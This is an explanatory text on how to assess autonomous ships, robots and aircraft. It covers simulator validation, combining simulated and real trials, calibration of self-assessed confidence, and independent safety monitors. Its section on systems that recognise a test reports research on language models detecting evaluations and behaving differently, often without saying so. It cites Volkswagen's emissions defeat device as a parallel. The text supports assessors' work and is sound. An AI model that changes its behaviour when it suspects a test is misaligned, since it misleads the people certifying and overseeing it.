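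A simulator can predict a ship's turning circle well and its radar detections badly, so an assessor has to validate it separately for each behaviour. A review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, *State of the art document on Validation of simulation models for ship manoeuvring* (2015), found that nobody in maritime simulation had produced a good description of how to validate a ship-handling model. DNV now has a recommended practice for simulation models. An assessor following it first determines how much confidence the intended use requires, then examines the model's supplier, and finally examines the model itself, which includes comparing it with reality.

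The most direct way to compare simulation with real operation is a paired run, in which the assessor sails an encounter, records the wind, the current and the ships' starting positions and speeds, and repeats the encounter in the simulator from the same start. Comparing the performance index from the two runs is more informative than checking that both passed. Suppose that in ten pairs the real ship came 40 metres closer to the other vessel than the simulated one on average, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. For a simulated closest approach of 620 metres, the predicted real one is 580 metres. If the differences follow a bell curve, the 95% band is about 509 to 651 metres, which is entirely above the 500-metre limit. For a simulated approach of 600 metres, the band starts at 489 metres, so that simulated pass is not enough to conclude that the real ship would also pass.

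The real result in each pair varies too. *Uncertainty of Sea Trials Results Used for Validation of Ship Manoeuvring Simulation Models* found that repeated turning circles by the Norwegian research vessel *Gunnerus* could differ a great deal even in fairly calm conditions. An assessor should therefore repeat some real encounters. If repeats of the same encounter differ with a standard deviation of 25 metres, most of the 30-metre spread in the example comes from variation at sea, and only about 17 metres (30² − 25² ≈ 17²) from the simulator. The 40-metre average difference, however, is the simulator's error, and the developer can look for its cause.

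Trials that the developer used to tune the simulator do not count as validation, because the simulator will match them even if it matches nothing else. The pairs of simulated and real trials should also include failures. Some robotics researchers now replace hand-built physics with a learned simulator, which predicts the camera images that would follow each of the robot's actions. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) identifies "failure insensitivity" in such models. One of its measures is whether the prediction for a failing action is closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. A simulator with this defect would match the real result in every successful trial but be useless for estimating how often the robot fails.

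### Correcting simulated results with a few real trials

Paired runs can do more than accept or reject a simulator. If *f* is the result of a simulated run and *y* the result of its real twin, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

corrected estimate = average of *f* over all simulated runs + average of (*y* − *f*) over the pairs.

The first average is precise but may be wrong, and the second measures by how much. The ship in the earlier example succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. Suppose the assessor sails 50 of those missions for real, and the real ship succeeds in 45 of them, while the simulated ship succeeded in 48. The real success rate is 6 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 95 − 6 = 89%. This is lower than the 90% from the real trials alone because those 50 missions were slightly easier than average in simulation (96% success rather than 95%).

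The width of the interval depends on which missions failed. Suppose the real ship failed the same two missions as the simulated one, plus three more. The differences are then −1 in three pairs and 0 in 47, with a variance of 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.0564. Adding the two sources of uncertainty gives

standard error = √(0.0564/50 + 0.95 × 0.05/10,000) = 0.034,

and a 95% interval of about 82 to 96%. It is 15 times as wide as the interval from simulation alone. Three disagreements are also few for a bell curve, and an exact interval for 3 in 50 is lopsided enough to put the lower end nearer 78%.

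Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. Increasing the simulated runs from 10,000 to a million would narrow the interval only from ±6.60 points to ±6.58, while using 200 pairs that disagreed at the same rate would narrow it to ±3.3 points.

The correction is still worthwhile, because the 50 real trials alone would give an interval of 8.3 points either side, and matching the corrected interval would take about 79 real trials. That benefit disappears if the simulator predicts the wrong failures. If the real ship had completed the two missions that failed in simulation and failed five others, the same calculation would give 10.2 points either side, and the assessor would have done better to use the real trials alone.

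None of this is enough to support a claim that failures are very rare. Suppose the ship completes 30,000 simulated missions without a failure, which by the 3/*N* rule supports an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate in simulation, and that the simulator agrees with reality in all 50 pairs. By the same rule applied to the 50 pairs, the real ship could still fail on up to 6% of the missions that the simulated ship completes. The upper limit for the real ship is therefore about 6%, roughly 600 times the limit for the simulated ship.

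### How many real trials a simulator saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated results across the pairs. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, who work mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, multiply the simulated results by a weight before using them in the correction. With the best weight, *n* pairs and *k* further simulated runs, the variance of the corrected estimate is

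(variance of a real result / *n*) × (1 − ρ² *k*/(*k* + *n*)).

The second factor cannot fall below 1 − ρ², however large *k* becomes. At a correlation of 0.9, unlimited simulation can replace about four-fifths of the real trials. At 0.7 it can replace about half, and at 0.3 less than a tenth. If the correlation is low, Luo and colleagues suggest training a model on some of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scenario. The pairs used for training cannot also be used for the correction, so the training has to raise the correlation enough to make up for their loss.

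In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) measured the saving on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. One of the two policies they tested had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the other was a general-purpose policy with further training on seven objects. For each calculation, they drew 60 paired results at random from trials with about 120 real objects, then added as many as 700 simulated objects for the first policy and about 2,100 for the second.

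| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Average real score | Average simulated score, same objects | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.82 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.93 | None |

These savings are smaller than Luo's formula suggests, presumably because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are guaranteed to hold for small samples, which are wider. They argue that the guarantee is worth having. In their tests, the intervals from Luo's method could miss the true average more often than stated as the number of simulated runs grew.

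The last two rows come from the same robot, simulator and policy, and differ only in one starting position. The averages imply that the policy scored only about 0.35 from the fourth position, compared with 0.98 from the other three. The policy also did poorly from the fourth position in simulation, which accounts for most of the correlation of 0.59. Among the three easy positions, the simulator could not predict which objects the arm would drop. A good correlation over a wide range of conditions may therefore show only that the simulator distinguishes hard conditions from easy ones.

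With three positions, including the simulator made the intervals wider. This happened because Badithela and colleagues give the simulated results full weight, and the differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores. Luo's method would have reduced the weight to almost zero, which avoids the widening, but the assessor has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs of real and simulated scores.

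To get even moderate correlations, Badithela and colleagues scanned the background, matched the cameras, and used the same random seeds in both halves of each pair. For each real starting position, they averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions. They also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible, so an uncorrected simulated score would overstate how well the policy performs.

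The method requires the paired and the extra simulated cases to come from the same population. Here the extra objects came from a separate online collection, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The general policy averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the extra ones, so the extra objects were probably somewhat harder. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.83. Part of that gap may reflect the choice of objects rather than the simulator's error. A shipping assessor would face the same problem if the real trials took place in a sheltered fjord and the simulations covered the open sea.

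Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine simulated and real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) treats the estimate as a series of bets and presents this as a complement to corrections like those described here.

### Changes after the assessment

A corrected estimate applies to the ship as it was on the day of the trials, but steering gear wears and hulls gather weed. If a worn rudder starts a turn ten seconds late, a ship at 12 knots travels about 60 metres further before turning, which uses up half of a 120-metre margin. Assessors can allow for this by treating wear as another condition in the operating envelope. They test with the rudder slowed to, say, 70% of its rated speed, and the regulator approves the ship only while its rudder moves faster than that.

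New surroundings are harder to allow for, because the assessor may not know which feature matters. One extra starting position reduced the robot arm's average score from 0.98 to 0.83, and the shirt-folding policy of Kress-Gazit and colleagues failed because a laboratory had been reorganised. The surroundings may also change in response to the system. If mariners learn that unmanned ships always give way, some may start cutting in front of them, and the traffic records used in the assessment would no longer apply.

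A system that keeps learning in service changes even if its surroundings do not. Perez pointed out in *Australian Defence Magazine* that the operational environment then affects the system's behaviour. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) warn that the behaviour of a ship with such a system may drift from what its developer documented for approval. They note that European rules on marine equipment take design changes into account but do not explicitly require new software tests. They think a single approval may not be enough and that assessment may have to continue throughout the system's life.

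The calculations assume a fixed success rate θ, which the tests are used to estimate. If the system learns between missions, θ changes, and (*R* + 1)/(*N* + 2) includes results from earlier versions of the system. The simplest remedy is to switch off learning at sea. The ship records data, and the developer retrains the software ashore, repeats the tests and releases the new version as an ordinary software update. An owner who needs the ship to adapt during a voyage has to rely much more on monitoring in service.

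### Systems that recognise a test

Perez argues for testing machines in simulation partly because autonomy "does not relax when being tested in a virtual environment". A candidate pilot may take a simulator test less seriously, knowing that mistakes in it cannot kill anyone. But if the simulator gives a fixed controller exactly the inputs it would receive at sea, the controller will issue the same commands, apart from any randomness built into it.

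The inputs are never exactly the same, though. Usually this matters only because of the simulator's errors, which paired runs can measure. But software can also use the difference to identify a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed the fixed controllers in its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run full pollution controls only then.

Language models can develop evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI company OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This matters when assessing an autonomous system that uses a language model to plan or make decisions.

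A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence from 2026 on whether it does is mixed. The clearest effects appear when researchers intervene. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measured how far models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. A talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment by Anthropic on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

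When a model recognises a test without being prompted, the recognition seems to affect its behaviour less, at least in models that anyone can download. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added and removed statements of awareness in such models' reasoning and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested tend to behave more safely, and that awareness itself made one model refuse more often on one benchmark. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined changes in behaviour closely in just one model.

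Recognising a test seems able to change how a system behaves, by an amount that depends on the model and the task. If the system behaves in unrecognised tests as it does in service, its measured success rate can exceed the real one by no more than the share of tests it recognises. For example, if it recognises 20.6% of tests and its measured rate is 95%, the real rate could be as low as about 74%, but only if it succeeded in every test it recognised.

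The difficulty is in measuring that share. Researchers usually count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise one and write nothing about it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

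| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

From the first row alone, the problem would seem to have nearly gone away. The second row may overstate it, because the question itself can prompt a suspicion the model did not have during the task. Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect unspoken recognition from a model's internal activity, using a model they had trained to signal it, but none of their methods was reliable.

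More realistic scenery may not help much either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition of the evaluation depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. For a ship's planning agent, a believable voyage order would therefore be more useful than better wave graphics.

Paired trials can measure the effect of the system recognising a test, along with the simulator's other errors, but only if the system does not also recognise the real trial as a test. A sea trial with observers on board and an unusual number of near misses may be as easy to identify as a simulation. The assessor should therefore take the real results from ordinary service, replay the recorded voyages in the simulator, and compare what the system did in each.

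## Systems that assess their own competency while operating

The surf-monitoring aircraft's success probability of 0.76 is an average over its operating envelope, but someone deciding whether to launch it this morning needs the probability for this morning's conditions. An aircraft that measured the wind and tested its servos before take-off could report that probability and revise it during flight if conditions changed.

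Australian defence personnel told Perez that they most wanted accurate reports of this kind. These reports would be especially useful to people who don't know the machine well. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) notes that soldiers need only ten days of training to operate the small Raven reconnaissance drone, so they may have little idea of how it behaves in bad weather.

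### Comparing predicted outcomes with a standard

Israelsen and colleagues call their method for producing such reports Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. A person sets a standard for the mission, the system simulates the mission many times, and a formula converts the margin between the results and the standard into a score. The method has five factors:

- alignment with user intent, or whether the system has turned the user's instructions into the right goals;
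- model validity, or whether its model of the world matches what it observes;
- solver quality, or whether its planning is good enough given its limited computing power;
- outcome assessment, or whether the outcomes it predicts meet the standard;
- past experience, or how it and similar systems have done on similar tasks.

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out only outcome assessment and solver quality in detail. For the other three they discuss possible approaches.

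Outcome assessment starts from the margin by which each simulated run beats or misses the standard. Let *G* be the average gain over the standard, counting runs that miss it as zero, and let *L* be the average shortfall, counting runs that meet it as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

(*G* − *L*) / (*G* + *L*),

which runs from −1, when every run misses the standard, to +1, when every run beats it.

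Take the doughnut truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang. Suppose nine of ten simulated deliveries take 30, 35, 35, 40, 40, 45, 45, 50 and 50 minutes, and in the tenth the gang catches the truck. A capture has no delivery time, so the evaluator counts it as 120 minutes. The same ten runs give very different scores under a lenient and a strict time limit:

| | Limit of 60 minutes | Limit of 40 minutes |
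|---|---|---|
| Runs within the limit | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average minutes early, *G* | 17 | 2 |
| Average minutes late, *L* | 6 | 11 |
| Score | +0.48 | −0.69 |

A score of +0.48 does not mean a 48% chance of success. The score also depends on counting a capture as 120 minutes. If the evaluator counted it as 240 minutes, the lenient score would fall from +0.48 to −0.03, although the truck would still deliver on time in nine runs out of ten. The evaluator therefore has to decide how bad a capture is before seeing the results, as with any other limit.

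For outcomes that are simply success or failure, Israelsen and colleagues suggest ignoring the size of the margins and using the odds of success, which here are 9 to 1 under the lenient limit and 1 to 1 under the strict one. This version carries the same information as a success probability and is easier to check afterwards. Neither version indicates how many simulations it is based on. If ten runs all beat the standard, the score is +1, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 0.7.

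Good software can still get a low score. In one set of 10,000 simulated deliveries, the truck followed the best plan its model allowed, but the gang still caught it slightly more than half the time, so its score was negative. On other maps, the score rose with the number of routes available to the truck. A dispatcher who saw the low score could keep the truck at the depot or send it somewhere else.

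### Checking the quality of the planning

The truck's onboard planner has to choose a route quickly, so it may miss a better one. To measure solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues compare its simulated results with those of a "trusted" planner that uses more computing power. The trusted planner needs too much computation to run before every delivery, so they ran it in advance on 341 random road networks and trained a surrogate model to predict the trusted planner's performance on a new one. A score of 1 means the onboard planner does as well as the trusted one, and a score near 0 means it does much worse.

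They also compared planners directly on two maps. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner, which looked nine ahead. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that looked seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that looked 25 ahead. A truck that performed well on the small map would therefore have been a poor choice for the large one.

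A planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the large map, better than planners that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that those planners lost time because they looked far enough ahead to detect danger and delay, but not far enough to find a way around it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a little more computing power always improves performance.

The supervisor needs to see both scores together. On the easiest map, the truck's outcome score fell to −1 when its planner had not finished working out a plan. The score correctly predicted failure, but a supervisor who saw only that score would have blamed the roads instead of the unfinished plan.

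### Deciding when to reassess

A score calculated at the depot goes out of date if a road closes. The system could recalculate it every few seconds, but simulating the rest of the mission takes computing power that a small robot may not be able to spare. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, have the robot recalculate only when its observations stop matching its predictions:

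1. Before the mission, simulate it many times and store the predictions for each moment.
2. Compare the simulated outcomes with the standard and report the confidence.
3. During the mission, compare each observation with the stored prediction for that moment.
4. If an observation is surprising enough, simulate the rest of the mission from the current position, replace the stored predictions and report the new confidence.

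Conlon and colleagues measure surprise with the surprise index, which is the total probability of all the observations that were less likely than the one the robot made. A lower index means more surprise. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to seeing no craters ahead, 0.30 to one, 0.08 to two and 0.02 to three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. They set the threshold at 0.05, so two craters would trigger a reassessment and one would not.

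When the observations are counts, this definition can trigger a reassessment even after a correct prediction. If the model gave a probability of 0.97 to seeing no craters and the robot saw none, the probabilities of the less likely observations would add up to only 0.03. Adding the probability of the actual observation, and of any equally likely ones, to the total avoids this.

Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered supplies to one of three places after a disaster. Driving over too many craters broke the robot, and dust made its movements erratic. In one condition, the robot chose its destination at random. In a second, it assessed all three at the start and chose the one with the highest confidence. In a third, it could also reassess and change destination on the way. Each condition had 100 deliveries in a fixed environment and 100 in one where the obstacles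 moved without warning at the tenth time step.

In the fixed environment, both kinds of assessment led to more deliveries than random choice, and reassessing did not increase deliveries further. When the obstacles moved, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In a second experiment, the reported confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished. The test favoured the method in one respect, because the robot's internal model moved exactly as the simulated robot did and only its map could be wrong.

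In the aircraft study, Conlon and colleagues removed that advantage. Their simulated drone had to search for several targets in varying wind, and it used a neural network trained on recorded flights to model how it moves. They report that the drone's self-assessments still followed changes in its ability to meet the mission's goals.

### Surprise in a stream of measurements

Most sensors produce continuous measurements, and listing every less likely measurement is impossible. Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, found an exact formula for measurements that follow a bell curve. If **y** holds the measurements, **μ** the predicted values and **Σ** their predicted covariances, then

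*ε* = (**y** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**y** − **μ**),

surprise index = 1 − *F*(*ε*),

where *F* is the cumulative chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured number. For a position in two dimensions, this simplifies to e^(−*ε*/2). If a ship's predicted position has a standard deviation of 10 metres in each direction, a fix 20 metres away has an *ε* of 4 and an index of 0.14. A fix 30 metres away has an index of 0.01.

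When the model is right, the index is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.05 will therefore trigger a needless reassessment about once in 20 checks, which uses some computing time but does no other harm.

Ratheesh and colleagues calculate the index over all the measurements since the start, which makes small but persistent errors visible. They simulated a spacecraft whose sensor was better or worse than its model assumed, with 100 runs for each case. When the real error variance was 1.5 or 2 times the assumed one, the index went to zero. A single reading would hardly reveal such a difference. But over 100 readings of six quantities each, a variance 1.5 times the assumed one would make the average squared error about 1.5 times the predicted one, while chance alone rarely moves that average more than 12% from the prediction.

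When the sensor was better than assumed, the index went to 1. A monitor that reacts only to low values would miss this error, which makes a system too cautious and may lead it to reject missions it could complete.

The main test used software that had learned by trial and error to keep a spacecraft on a halo orbit, an unstable path shaped by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth. The software received a noisy measurement and ordered a correction 15 times per orbit. Ratheesh and colleagues ran 100 simulations with the starting uncertainty used in training, 100 with three times as much, and 100 with five times as much. In all three sets, the spacecraft followed the intended orbit for more than two-thirds of the way round. The index averaged about 0.5 during that stretch and dropped when the spacecraft began to stray, which happened earlier when the starting uncertainty was larger.

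The index therefore detected the departure as it happened but did not predict it. Its usefulness to an operator depends on how much time remains to correct the orbit. It also takes a lot of computation over a long mission, because each new measurement enlarges the matrix **Σ** that the computer has to invert.

### Learning from earlier runs

A robot may still finish its job after a surprising observation, such as a camera image that is darker than expected. Past runs in poor light are good evidence of whether it will. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues use such records to predict success.

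They first list the assumptions behind the robot's software, for example that the camera image is sharp, that obstacles stay still and that the wheels turn at the expected speed. Small programs called alignment checkers test these assumptions throughout the task. Other programs, called progress checkers, measure how far the robot has got. The method then finds past runs with similar readings and calculates

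predicted total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × *η*,

where *η* is how many times longer than planned the rest of a past run took. Suppose a robot has used 60 seconds of a 220-second limit and its plan needs another 100. If the five most similar past runs had values of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5, the predicted totals are 170, 180, 200, 240 and 310 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the predicted probability of success is 60% if all five count equally. The actual method gives more weight to the most similar runs.

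Cao and colleagues tried this on two simulated robots that had to navigate mazes and on a real robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. For all three, the predicted probability of success was much lower, on average, in runs that went on to fail. The alignment checkers distinguished good runs from bad ones earlier than the progress checkers did. But the self-assessment for one of the simulated robots took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that controlled it, so a developer with limited time might do better to improve the robot.

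*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) combines prior knowledge with observations made during operation to estimate a range for how often each relevant event occurs. It then uses those ranges in a mathematical model of the mission to calculate a range for the mission's probability of success. The paper applies this method to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs structures.

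For example, suppose a robot's thruster cuts out at random. Experts put the rate at 0.01 to 0.03 times an hour, and the assessor treats their opinion as equivalent to 50 hours of observation with 0.5 to 1.5 cut-outs. A five-hour mission then has a probability of 0.86 to 0.95 of avoiding a cut-out. After 50 more hours without one, the estimated rate falls to between 0.5 and 1.5 per 100 hours, and the range for the mission rises to 0.93 to 0.98. If the thruster had cut out once in those 50 hours, the range would be 0.88 to 0.93. The robot can repeat this calculation during a mission and turn back if the lower end of the range falls too far. The range accounts for uncertainty about the rates of events in the model, but not for events missing from the model.

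### Experiments with human supervisors

Self-assessments are meant to help people decide when to rely on a system. In an experiment that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people recruited online supervised simulated doughnut deliveries. Each participant saw a series of maps showing the truck, the gang and the destination, and decided whether to authorise or cancel each delivery. Some also saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality or both, expressed in words, and a control group saw neither. Participants earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if they authorised one that ended in capture, and lost a little if they cancelled.

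The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups and reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues consider it reasonable that the increase in trust was small, because the delivery task was difficult and the truck often failed.

A later experiment had similar results when it compared real reports with randomly generated ones, which makes it unlikely that people did better merely because they had something to read. The reports also helped in another experiment, which used a physical robot that participants could watch succeed or fail.

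These results are encouraging for accurate reports. Inaccurate reports may be more of a problem in service, because a supervisor who has seen 50 accurate ones will probably not question the next. A useful experiment would be to give some participants reports from a truck with a faulty model and test whether they do worse than people who have only the map.

### When the model is wrong

A system calculates its confidence from a model or from past runs, so it can be confidently wrong if these no longer match its situation. Israelsen and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overestimate how well they do it. In their example, a gang saves fuel by waiting in ambush at places that are hard to escape. If the truck's model assumes that the gang gives chase, the simulated deliveries go as well as before, so the score does not change. The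 surprise index would help only if a sensor detected the gang before the truck reached it. Other trucks' experience could give an earlier warning, which is one reason for including past experience among the five factors.

Reassessment doesn't correct errors in a system's model, because the new simulations use the same model. Suppose a robot slips on wet ground, but its model doesn't include slipping. The robot keeps ending up in places that are unlikely under the model, and each time this triggers new simulations that also leave out slipping. The reported confidence may stay high throughout. A supervisor should therefore treat frequent reassessments as a warning, whatever confidence they produce.

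Cao and colleagues observed overconfidence twice. In one test, they damaged a simulated robot's wheel so that the robot moved in circles, a fault at least twice as severe as any in its past runs. The alignment checkers detected that assumptions had been violated, but the method went on predicting success for a long time. The formula contributes to this overconfidence because it scales the weights of the most similar past runs to add up to 1, even if none of them is very similar. A simple precaution would be to report how much the most similar past run differs from the current one and give no prediction when the difference exceeds some limit.

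In the other test, a person moved each block away just as the robot arm reached for it. The checker meant to detect moving objects did not work properly, and predictions based only on the alignment checkers remained optimistic for the full minute that the person kept doing this. Predictions that included progress turned pessimistic after 30 to 40 seconds because the robot was making none. Measuring progress is a slower way to detect problems, but it catches ones that nobody wrote a checker for.

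### Calibration

A system's reported probabilities of success are calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the missions for which it reported 80%, and likewise for other values. To check this, the assessor records the probability before each mission, groups missions with similar probabilities and compares each group's reported probabilities with its actual success rate.

Israelsen and colleagues describe using the Brier score as an overall measure. It is the average of

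(reported probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. Suppose a ship undertakes 200 missions. It succeeds in 95 of 100 in good weather and 45 of 100 in bad weather, or 70% overall. Different ways of reporting would score as follows:

| Reported probability of success | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 every time | 0.25 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.25 |
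| 0.7 every time | 0.21 |
| 0.95 in good weather, 0.45 in bad | 0.15 |

The overconfident ship in the first row does no better than one that reports even odds every time. The third ship is calibrated overall, but its reports don't help decide which missions to cancel. An incompetent ship can also get a perfect Brier score if it always fails and always reports a zero probability of success.

Checking calibration takes many missions. If a system reports a 90% chance of success for each of 20 missions and succeeds in 15, the result is suspicious but not conclusive, because a calibrated system would do that badly about 4% of the time. A reported 99.9% chance is much harder to check. By the 3/*N* rule, supporting it takes about 3,000 missions without a failure.

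Supervisors can also distort the record by acting on the reports. If they cancel every mission with a reported probability of success below 0.6, nobody finds out how those missions would have gone, and a system that is far too pessimistic in bad weather will never be corrected. The owner could have the system attempt some of these missions in places where failure would do little harm, such as a closed test area.

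### What an outside monitor adds

The five factors offer some protection against overconfidence, because a poor score for model validity casts doubt on a good score for outcomes. Israelsen and colleagues consider this protection limited, since most of the data come from the system's own version of the task. They also warn that a system could exploit loopholes in the standard, especially if the standard and the system's goals rely on the same rewards.

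A separate monitor can use different evidence from the system it checks. On an unmanned ship, it could use its own radar to measure the distance to the nearest vessel and alert the operator at 700 metres, regardless of the confidence the ship's software reports. Such a monitor can be much simpler than the steering software because it does not have to plan a route or decide which ship should give way. It can also store each reported probability and the actual outcome where the ship's software cannot alter them, which gives the owner an independent record for checking calibration.

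How much the monitor adds depends on how independent it is of the ship's self-assessment. Suppose each misses 10% of dangerous situations. If the misses are unrelated, both fail together in 1% of dangerous situations. If both rely on the same radar, and that radar causes all the misses, they fail together in 10%, and the monitor adds nothing. Littlewood and Strigini's point about separately written programs also applies here, because even two different radars may both miss a small wooden boat in heavy rain.

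False alarms are the other limit. If one mission in 1,000 becomes dangerous and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, the operator will get about ten false alarms for every real one and may stop responding promptly. Raising the alarm at 600 metres instead of 700 would reduce the false alarms, but at 12 knots the operator would have about 16 seconds less to act.

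## Reporting the uncertainty and making the decision

A monitor helps the operator once a vessel is at sea. Before it sails, others must decide whether to certify, insure or buy the vessel, usually from test results they did not produce. Perez wrote in Australian Defence Magazine that many of them would need independent help, and he expected a new branch of industry to provide it.

| Who | What they decide | What they most need to see |
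|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether the system may operate, and where | The interval, the worst conditions, and the conditions nobody tested |
| Insurer | The premium and how much money to hold in reserve | The cost of each kind of failure, and the chance that many copies fail together |
| Buyer | Which system suits its own missions | Results for each condition, to combine with its own weather and traffic |
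| Developer | What to repair next | Recordings of individual failures |

A single success probability is not enough for any of them, and it is easy to misread. Success rates of 96% and 98% sound similar, but the first means twice as many failures, so it helps to report failures per 1,000 missions as well.

### A one-page report

Take an invented vessel, a 12-metre boat that maps the seabed near a port without a crew. During its trials a safety crew stayed on board, and any mission in which they took over counted as a failure. The report might begin like this:

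| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Survey vessel with software version 4.2 |
| Task | Two-hour surveys by day, within 5 nautical miles of the port |
| Success | Covers the planned lines, stays at least 500 metres from other vessels, and keeps out of water less than 3 metres deep |
| Evidence | 1,200 missions at sea, 400 in each range of wind |
| Main result | 44 failures expected per 1,000 missions (95% interval 35 to 54) |
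| Assumptions | Ten years of port records give the right share for each wind; missions are independent; traffic stays as it was in the trials |
| Not tested | Night, fog, winds above 30 knots, radar failure, false GPS signals |

The results by condition would follow:

| Wind | Share of missions | Successes | Estimated success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 knots | 50% | 396 of 400 | 98.8% | 97.5 to 99.6% |
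| 10 to 20 knots | 40% | 388 of 400 | 96.8% | 94.8 to 98.3% |
| 20 to 30 knots | 10% | 300 of 400 | 74.9% | 70.5 to 79.0% |
| All missions | 100% | | 95.6% | 94.6 to 96.5% |

The vessel succeeded in 90% of its trial missions. Its estimated success rate in ordinary service is higher because a third of the trials took place in strong wind, but only a tenth of ordinary missions should. Anyone comparing this vessel with a rival needs to know whether the rival's manufacturer is quoting a success rate from trials or an estimate for ordinary service.

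As with the aircraft, the overall interval assumes that the share of missions in each wind condition is correct. If strong wind occurred on 15% of missions, and light wind on correspondingly fewer, the estimate would fall to 94.4%, just outside the interval. A good report would include that calculation, since the port's records may not match next year's weather.

A seller would most like to leave out the row of untested conditions, but without it, a buyer could reasonably assume that a vessel with a 95.6% success rate can work at night.

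### When approval pays

Let *B* be the benefit of a successful mission and *C* the cost of a failed one, both compared with sending a crewed boat. If the success probability is *p*, approval brings an average gain per mission of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose a successful survey saves £2,000 in crew costs, and a failed one costs £38,000 on average, counting lost work, investigations and the occasional collision. *C* is then 19 times *B*, and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. The survey vessel's 0.956 is just above this, so approving it gains about £230 per mission on average.

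If other people bear half the cost of failures, the owner's own *C* is £19,000 and its threshold drops to about 0.905. An owner acting purely in its own interest would therefore send out a vessel that does more harm than good overall, so a regulator should count everyone's losses.

The threshold also depends on the mission. Perez and colleagues wanted regulations to state a required probability for each class of mission, and thought that an unmanned aircraft might need a lower one for search and rescue at sea than for monitoring bush fires. They don't explain why, but finding a survivor is very valuable, and few people are underneath the aircraft at sea. If a failure is three times as bad as a success is good, the threshold is 0.75, and if it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.80. Their example aircraft, with a probability of 0.76 for horizontal position, would meet the first threshold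 but not the second.

A regulator who approves a vessel at 0.956 but would have refused it at 0.94 has implicitly put a value on how bad a failure would be. Stating that value is uncomfortable when someone could die, but it is easier to argue about once it is written down.

### When the average is enough

For a single mission with these stakes, the decision depends only on the average probability of success, not on the width of the interval. The expected gain changes linearly with the success rate, so a chance that the true rate is one point higher than estimated cancels an equal chance that it is one point lower.

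Uncertainty about a design's failure rate makes no difference to the choice between two designs with the same chance of success on a single mission, but it does matter when many copies share the same flaw. Suppose two designs each have a 96% chance of succeeding on their next mission. Testers know the first well, and it fails on 4% of missions. The second is probably faultless, but there is a 10% chance that a software mistake makes it fail on 40% of missions.

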